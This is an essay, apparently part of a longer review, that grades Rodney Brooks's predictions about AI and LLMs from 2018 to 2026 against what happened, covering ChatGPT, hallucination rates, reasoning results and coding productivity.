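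The paper is a sensible choice. Most earlier language networks read a sentence one word at a time and tended to lose information about the early words. A transformer compares tokens directly with one another and calculates how much each should influence the others. This calculation is the "attention" in the title, and it has little to do with what Brooks had seen his grandson do. Because a computer can make the comparisons for a whole passage at once during training, engineers could build far larger networks and train them on far more text.

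But the paper only had to satisfy a weak condition. Research ideas usually take years to become famous, so anything that became the big thing between 2023 and 2027 would very probably have had papers behind it by the end of 2017. Brooks himself explained his success by saying that "it always happens that way". If so, it is hard to see how he could also have been lucky. He also chose the paper afterwards, from the many that a technology this large builds on.

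The timing is more impressive. ChatGPT appeared a month before the prediction's window opened, but the prediction was about something "generally agreed upon". Brooks argues that LLMs were in the public mind in December 2022 but became the big thing only in 2023. This seems right, and his own note of January 2023 is some evidence that agreement had not yet formed, since it named a different favourite.

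The window was also riskier than it may look. Suppose big things in AI arrive at random at a steady average rate, and let q be the chance that a five-year period passes without one. For Brooks to be right, none could arrive from 2018 to 2022, which has probability q, and at least one had to arrive from 2023 to 2027, which has probability 1 − q. The chance of both is q(1 − q), which is never more than 1/4 whatever the rate. A forecaster who also decides what counts as a big thing has better odds. In 2022 Brooks named at least ten past "next big things", counting neural networks three times, so there is usually something that could pass for one.

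The problem with the claim is the phrase "beyond deep learning". LLMs are neural networks with many layers, trained by gradient-based methods, so they are deep learning by any ordinary definition. Brooks himself, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, traces a single line of research from the first models of neurons in 1943, through the deep learning breakthrough of 2012, to the LLMs of a decade later.

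His best defence is his reply to Yann, which he wrote long before he had a grade to protect. If "beyond deep learning" meant a new poster child, LLMs fit very well, but they fit the rest of the reply badly. He expected the bubble around deep learning to burst and a new one to form around something different, whereas the excitement about LLMs is excitement about a kind of deep learning. In January 2022 he looked at transformers, mentioned the hype over the language models built on them, and said he would probably deserve a bad grade if they were all that came along. He gave himself a good grade two years later, when LLMs were what had come along.

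A fair grader would therefore credit him for the timing of the hype but not for the technology. On a strict reading the prediction is still open, because BY 2027 allows until the end of that year for something that really goes beyond deep learning, but Brooks treats it as settled. In January 2026 he conceded that he had "no idea it would be LLMs", and said he had been predicting how fast research ideas, hype and deployment move and had never claimed to know what would be invented.

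### The Turing test drops out of the news

ChatGPT also affected a prediction about how people judge AI. Brooks had written that, no earlier than 2022, the press and researchers would "generally mature beyond" two supposed measures of progress, the Turing test and the three laws that robots obey in Isaac Asimov's science fiction. He commented, "I wish, I really wish."

Brooks's objection to the test is old. In the 2021 scorecard he quoted Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, two founders of the field, who pointed out in 1956 that a machine could in principle pass by looking up every reply in a suitable "dictionary", which few people would call thinking.

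The change did not come before its NET date. In January 2022, Brooks noted that both measures still appeared in the popular press. In January 2023, he reported that the Turing test had been missing from "all the breathless press coverage of ChatGPT and friends", whose performance was inconsistent but went far beyond the old comparisons. A year later, he cited a story in Nature about the test's absence and said that the change had happened.

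He offered no count of articles, and "all" is surely too strong for coverage on that scale. He didn't mention Asimov's laws, which were half of the prediction, in either note. In 2018 he had hoped journalists would see that the test was a poor measure, but by his own account they stopped mentioning it because chatbots became too fluent for the comparison to be interesting.

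## What Brooks said about ChatGPT and how it has held up

Brooks wrote only a few paragraphs about ChatGPT in January 2023. His advice was "Calm down people", and he admitted that readers would be disappointed not to get more. Much of his argument predated chatbots of this kind, since it came from his 2017 essay on the mistakes people make when predicting the future of AI.

One of those mistakes is to confuse performance with competence. If someone can discuss a radiological image with you, you can safely assume that they could also describe the weather outside the window and say roughly what February is like there. People are good at making such guesses about one another, but Brooks argued that the guesses fail with machines because a program can do very well at one task and be useless at closely related ones.

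Another mistake is to treat unfamiliar technology as magic, an idea Brooks took from the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. People who don't know how a thing works don't know its limits either, so they imagine it as incredibly powerful and dangerous, and no evidence can prove them wrong. Brooks later gave the example of Isaac Newton, who spent half his working life on alchemy because he couldn't have known that chemistry can't change the nucleus of an atom.

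Brooks thought people were making these mistakes again with ChatGPT. Admirers picked its best answers to post, and critics picked its silliest. Someone asking a new question can't tell in advance whether the answer will be good or silly, so people had to keep their hands on what he called the "information space steering wheel".

Brooks's precedent was deep learning, which was supposed to make radiologists and truck drivers redundant within a few years. Geoffrey Hinton, one of its pioneers, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously be better than them within five years. By 2023 there was a shortage of both radiologists and truck drivers, and both had useful new tools. This is good evidence about jobs but weaker evidence against Hinton's forecast that deep learning would read scans better than radiologists. A hospital can need more radiologists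 even if a program reads some scans better than they do.

### Next-word prediction and the "dream generator"

Brooks wrote that ChatGPT is in essence "picking the most likely word to follow all those that precede it". Suppose a model is continuing the text "The capital of Australia is", and gives "Canberra" a probability of 80%, "Sydney" 15% and everything else 5%. If it always picks the most likely word, it will write "Canberra" every time. Chatbots usually add some randomness, and if this one picks words in proportion to their probabilities, it will write "Sydney" about one time in seven. It is then quite likely to mention the Opera House, and the wrong answer will read as smoothly as the right one.

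In training, the model gets a penalty of −ln(p) for each word, where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next in the text. If that word was "Canberra", the penalty is −ln(0.8), or about 0.22. If it was "Sydney", the penalty is about 1.90. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average penalty over an enormous amount of text. The formula doesn't take truth into account, so if many people make the same mistake in writing, the model lowers its penalty by predicting the mistake.

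Brooks therefore called ChatGPT a "dream generator". Dreams sometimes contain an insight and sometimes make no sense, and nobody should base their life on them without questioning them. Newsweek's *The Myth Buster* put his view in terms of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between a liar, who must think he knows the truth, and a bullshitter, who need not.

Fluent text can be false, as the analogy suggests. But we can't conclude from the training objective that a model only repeats or blends what it has read. There are 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers, and no collection of text contains more than a small fraction of their sums. A network that can complete nearly any of these sums correctly must have learned some procedure that amounts to addition, rather than looking up the answers. We can find out whether a particular network has done so only by testing it.

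Brooks himself moved some way towards this view in January 2025, when he credited LLMs with more than a table of which words go together. He wrote that they are often "essentially looking up the question in the weights", but that, "miraculously", they also seem to infer a representation partly independent of any one human language, which is how they can translate.

His description was also incomplete in 2023. After training ChatGPT to predict the next word, OpenAI had people rank its replies and then trained it to produce the kind they preferred, so its probabilities no longer reflected only what people write on the web.

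### The readers' replies

One reader of the January post thought Brooks underestimated ChatGPT, arguing that at some level humans also produce their next output from their current state and past experience. The thread also included the suggestion that people's mental models are implicit in how they process things, much as an LLM's are. Brooks answered, "We must disagree and time will tell."

Another reader had tried to make ChatGPT fail. It often missed the point when explaining jokes, and it got simple logic problems and IQ-style number sequences wrong. But it also solved common-sense problems that the reader had expected it to fail. In one, it had to get a ring out of a storm drain using string and a sheaf of papers held together by a paper clip. In another, it had to make a plan in a science fiction world where most of the actions had made-up names. The reader admitted that these examples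 could be cherry-picked too, but found most of the answers "stunningly good".

The made-up words are the best evidence in the thread, because a model can't have memorized a plan that uses words nobody had written before. The reader still thought LLMs lacked an important kind of learning, the kind a child does by looking at things and handling them. Brooks has said much the same about robots for decades.

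Brooks did not read these comments until late March. He then wrote below them that he now felt he knew enough to address GPTs, the family of models behind ChatGPT, which was frank given how confident he had been in January.

### The March 2023 essay

Brooks published the longer essay, *What Will Transformers Transform?* (2023), within days. New Savanna's *Rodney Brooks sounds a cautionary note about GPTs* (2023) covered it on 24 March, ten days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Brooks wrote that a GPT "cannot reason, and it has no model of the world". In one of his examples, someone told ChatGPT that a table didn't fit in a car because it was too small, and asked what was too small. ChatGPT said the table was, and then agreed that a smaller car might help.

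The answer about the table is bad, but it doesn't support so general a conclusion. If a machine can succeed at a hard task and still fail at easy ones, then failing at an easy task doesn't show that it can't do hard ones. We would doubt the reasoning of a person who gave this answer, but Brooks had just warned against judging machines as we judge people.

He also repeated a report that GPT-4 had 100 trillion parameters, or learned weights, about 571 times as many as GPT-3. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's parameter count, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed the 100 trillion figure in January.

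Much of the essay argued that successful AI nearly always relies on a person to make up for its mistakes, such as a reader making sense of a rough translation or an operator helping a hospital robot that is stuck. Brooks also said that a chess expert working with a chess program beats any program playing alone. This was doubtful by 2023 because the programs had become so strong that a human partner added little, which suggests that the need for a person can be temporary.

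Brooks did think GPTs would be useful to people who could judge the output. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had told an interviewer in 2021 that an early version suggested software libraries for code he wanted to write, which was enough to get him started. Brooks had less luck when he asked ChatGPT how to make part of his compiler work on a new Apple chip. In the essay he reported that it perfectly explained how to do it for the old chip, which he had been doing for years. Retelling the story in January 2026, he said instead that ChatGPT had made up library calls. Both may have happened, but out-of-date knowledge is a different fault from confabulation.

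The essay ends with nine predictions for the period to 2030. Some are safe, such as the prediction that people will build surprising things nobody has yet conceived. Brooks was clearly right that it would become easier to build software that looks a lot like existing software. His prediction that no viable robotics application would make serious use of GPTs is more likely to prove wrong. In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That was a proof of concept, but the prediction still has four years to run.

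Brooks also asked whether he was wrong, and answered "Perhaps." He had seen so many hype cycles that he might be dismissing this one out of habit, as "a grumpy old guy who thinks he's seen it all".

The public heard a simpler message. In May 2023 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum ran an interview with him titled "Just Calm Down About GPT-4 Already", which Eponymous Pickle's *Rodney Brooks Talks about AI* (2023) shared with the comment "good points". In 2024 the Los Angeles Times presented his scorecard and asked readers in the headline if they were excited about AI and self-driving cars. Brooks himself linked the two in the March essay, where he offered the car industry's missed forecasts as a warning about GPT-4. But they are different technologies, so a good record of predictions about one is limited evidence for predictions about the other.

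### Testing the undated prediction

In the January 2023 post, Brooks made a prediction about LLMs without setting a date for it. They "may find a niche", he wrote, but are not the foundation for generally intelligent systems. He predicted that their novelty would wear off as people tried to build "real scalable systems" with them and found it very difficult to deliver on the hype.

Brooks wrote that LLMs "may" find a niche, and "niche" was the wrong word. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026, and *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, 2026) put its revenue at about $50 billion a year at the end of November. Because he wrote "may", his statement strictly can't be wrong, but nobody who expected use and revenue on this scale would have called it a niche.

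People have also built systems that work at very large scale. Whether they deliver on the hype depends on whose hype is meant. OpenAI's revenue had hardly changed in two months, and The Next Web (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter, which was more than the company's revenue.

The evidence from programming is similarly mixed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Developers did propose twice as many code changes, and the share later reverted did not rise. But Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% and software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Programmers clearly get a lot from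 these tools, but much of the extra code has not yet led to products.

Brooks gave no way to measure novelty, but his own observations suggest that it hasn't worn off. In August 2026 he wrote that San Francisco's buses had carried no advertisements for AI agents in mid-2025, and that a year later it was hard to find an AI advertisement on a bus for anything else. He meant this as an example of hype, but most of these agents run on LLMs.

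Nobody can settle the claim about general intelligence, because he set no test for it. Two related claims in the March essay are easier to check. He wrote that GPTs can't reason, and that if they ever produce original work, the originality will come from "some other sort of engine attached to them". *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, 2026) reported that an OpenAI model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by another model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026), most of the problems had needed only a single prompt. The claim that such models can't reason is no longer defensible.

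Brooks's warning that users can't know in advance which answers are sound has held up much better. A sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model that doesn't have the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining to answer. In autumn 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

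Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. The first gives wrong answers to 59% of the other 40, or about 24, so 28% of its answers are false. The second gives only one or two wrong answers, so under 3% of its answers are false. (The 60 is an assumption, and real models differ in how many questions they answer correctly.) Brooks was right that the problem would last. But both models produce their answers one token at a time, so next-word prediction alone can't explain a difference this large, and how a company trains its model evidently matters a great deal.

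### Are these still the systems he described?

Today's products do much more than predict the next word of ordinary text. Companies use reinforcement learning, in which they give their models problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and adjust the weights to favour the attempts that succeed. This rewards a model for correct answers, whereas next-word training rewards it for matching what people typically write. The software around the model can also search the web, run code, or send a proof to a program that checks every step.

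Of these additions, a search engine or a proof checker fits Brooks's description of an "other sort of engine" fairly well. Reinforcement learning doesn't, because it only changes the weights of the same network. The mathematics is therefore a problem for his claim about originality, even if the model had tools to help it.

In 2025 Brooks predicted that added machinery would box LLMs in and that companies would compete over it. He also thought that being able to explain "which data led to what outputs" would be the key to using LLMs safely. Companies have added a lot of machinery, so the first part is holding up well. But he could credit every success to the machinery and blame every failure on the LLM. A fair test would compare the same model with and without the machinery.

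In the 2026 scorecard, Brooks counted Google Gemini's links to its sources as progress on explanation. The links are useful for checking an answer, but they don't show which of the model's training data led to it. His prediction requires that kind of explanation.

### What he has said since

In January 2025 Brooks wrote that AI was not about to eliminate white-collar jobs, blue-collar jobs or coding as a job, or to revolutionize medicine or replace scientists. He compared the excitement over ChatGPT to the stories about Watson, the IBM computer that won the television quiz Jeopardy! in 2011. IBM then promised a physician's assistant, which never changed medicine much. Brooks thought people go along with such hype partly out of "Fear Of Being A Wimpy Techno-Pessimist And Looking Stupid Later".

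Nearly two years later there are still programmers and scientists, so most of the list stands as he worded it. But the list is mainly about whether people keep their jobs, which they can do even if the work changes completely. The line about scientists has held up worst, at least for mathematics, where a model can now answer questions that people had failed to answer for decades. The comparison with Watson also looks poor, since Watson never had nearly as many users as ChatGPT.

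By January 2026 Brooks thought more highly of some LLMs. He still wrote that an LLM gives "something that sounds like an answer", and he mentioned lawyers and judges who had cited precedents LLMs had made up. But he praised the "rapid evolution of coding assistants", which no longer caused programmers the kind of trouble he once had with his compiler. He attributed the improvement to boxing in, and added that more training "doesn't make things better necessarily". He called coding a narrow field, which is hard to reconcile with how much of the economy runs on software.

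In his August 2026 essay, Brooks wrote that a research idea needs ten to twenty years to reach a solid demonstration, while hype spreads much faster. He wrote that software typically takes twenty years or more to be in use at scale, and that a technology needs fifty or more to reshape the world economy. ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years, far faster than he allows for software. He has a point about businesses, which have to reorganize their work before they get the full benefit, and the gap between code written and software released may be a sign of that. The fifty-year claim can't be tested yet.

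In the most recent essay, *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does* (8 November 2026), Brooks credits neural networks and reinforcement learning with "tremendous success after success". He warns that they may still reach their limits, as steam power did around 1900, when it proved to be the wrong technology for aeroplanes. He says nobody knows when this will happen or how far the current methods can go, so researchers should already be working on their successors.

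This claim is much more cautious than his flat statement in January 2023 that LLMs were not the foundation for general intelligence, and it is easier to defend. By his own account, steam transformed the world repeatedly for around two hundred years, so the comparison gives little reason to expect current methods to fail soon.
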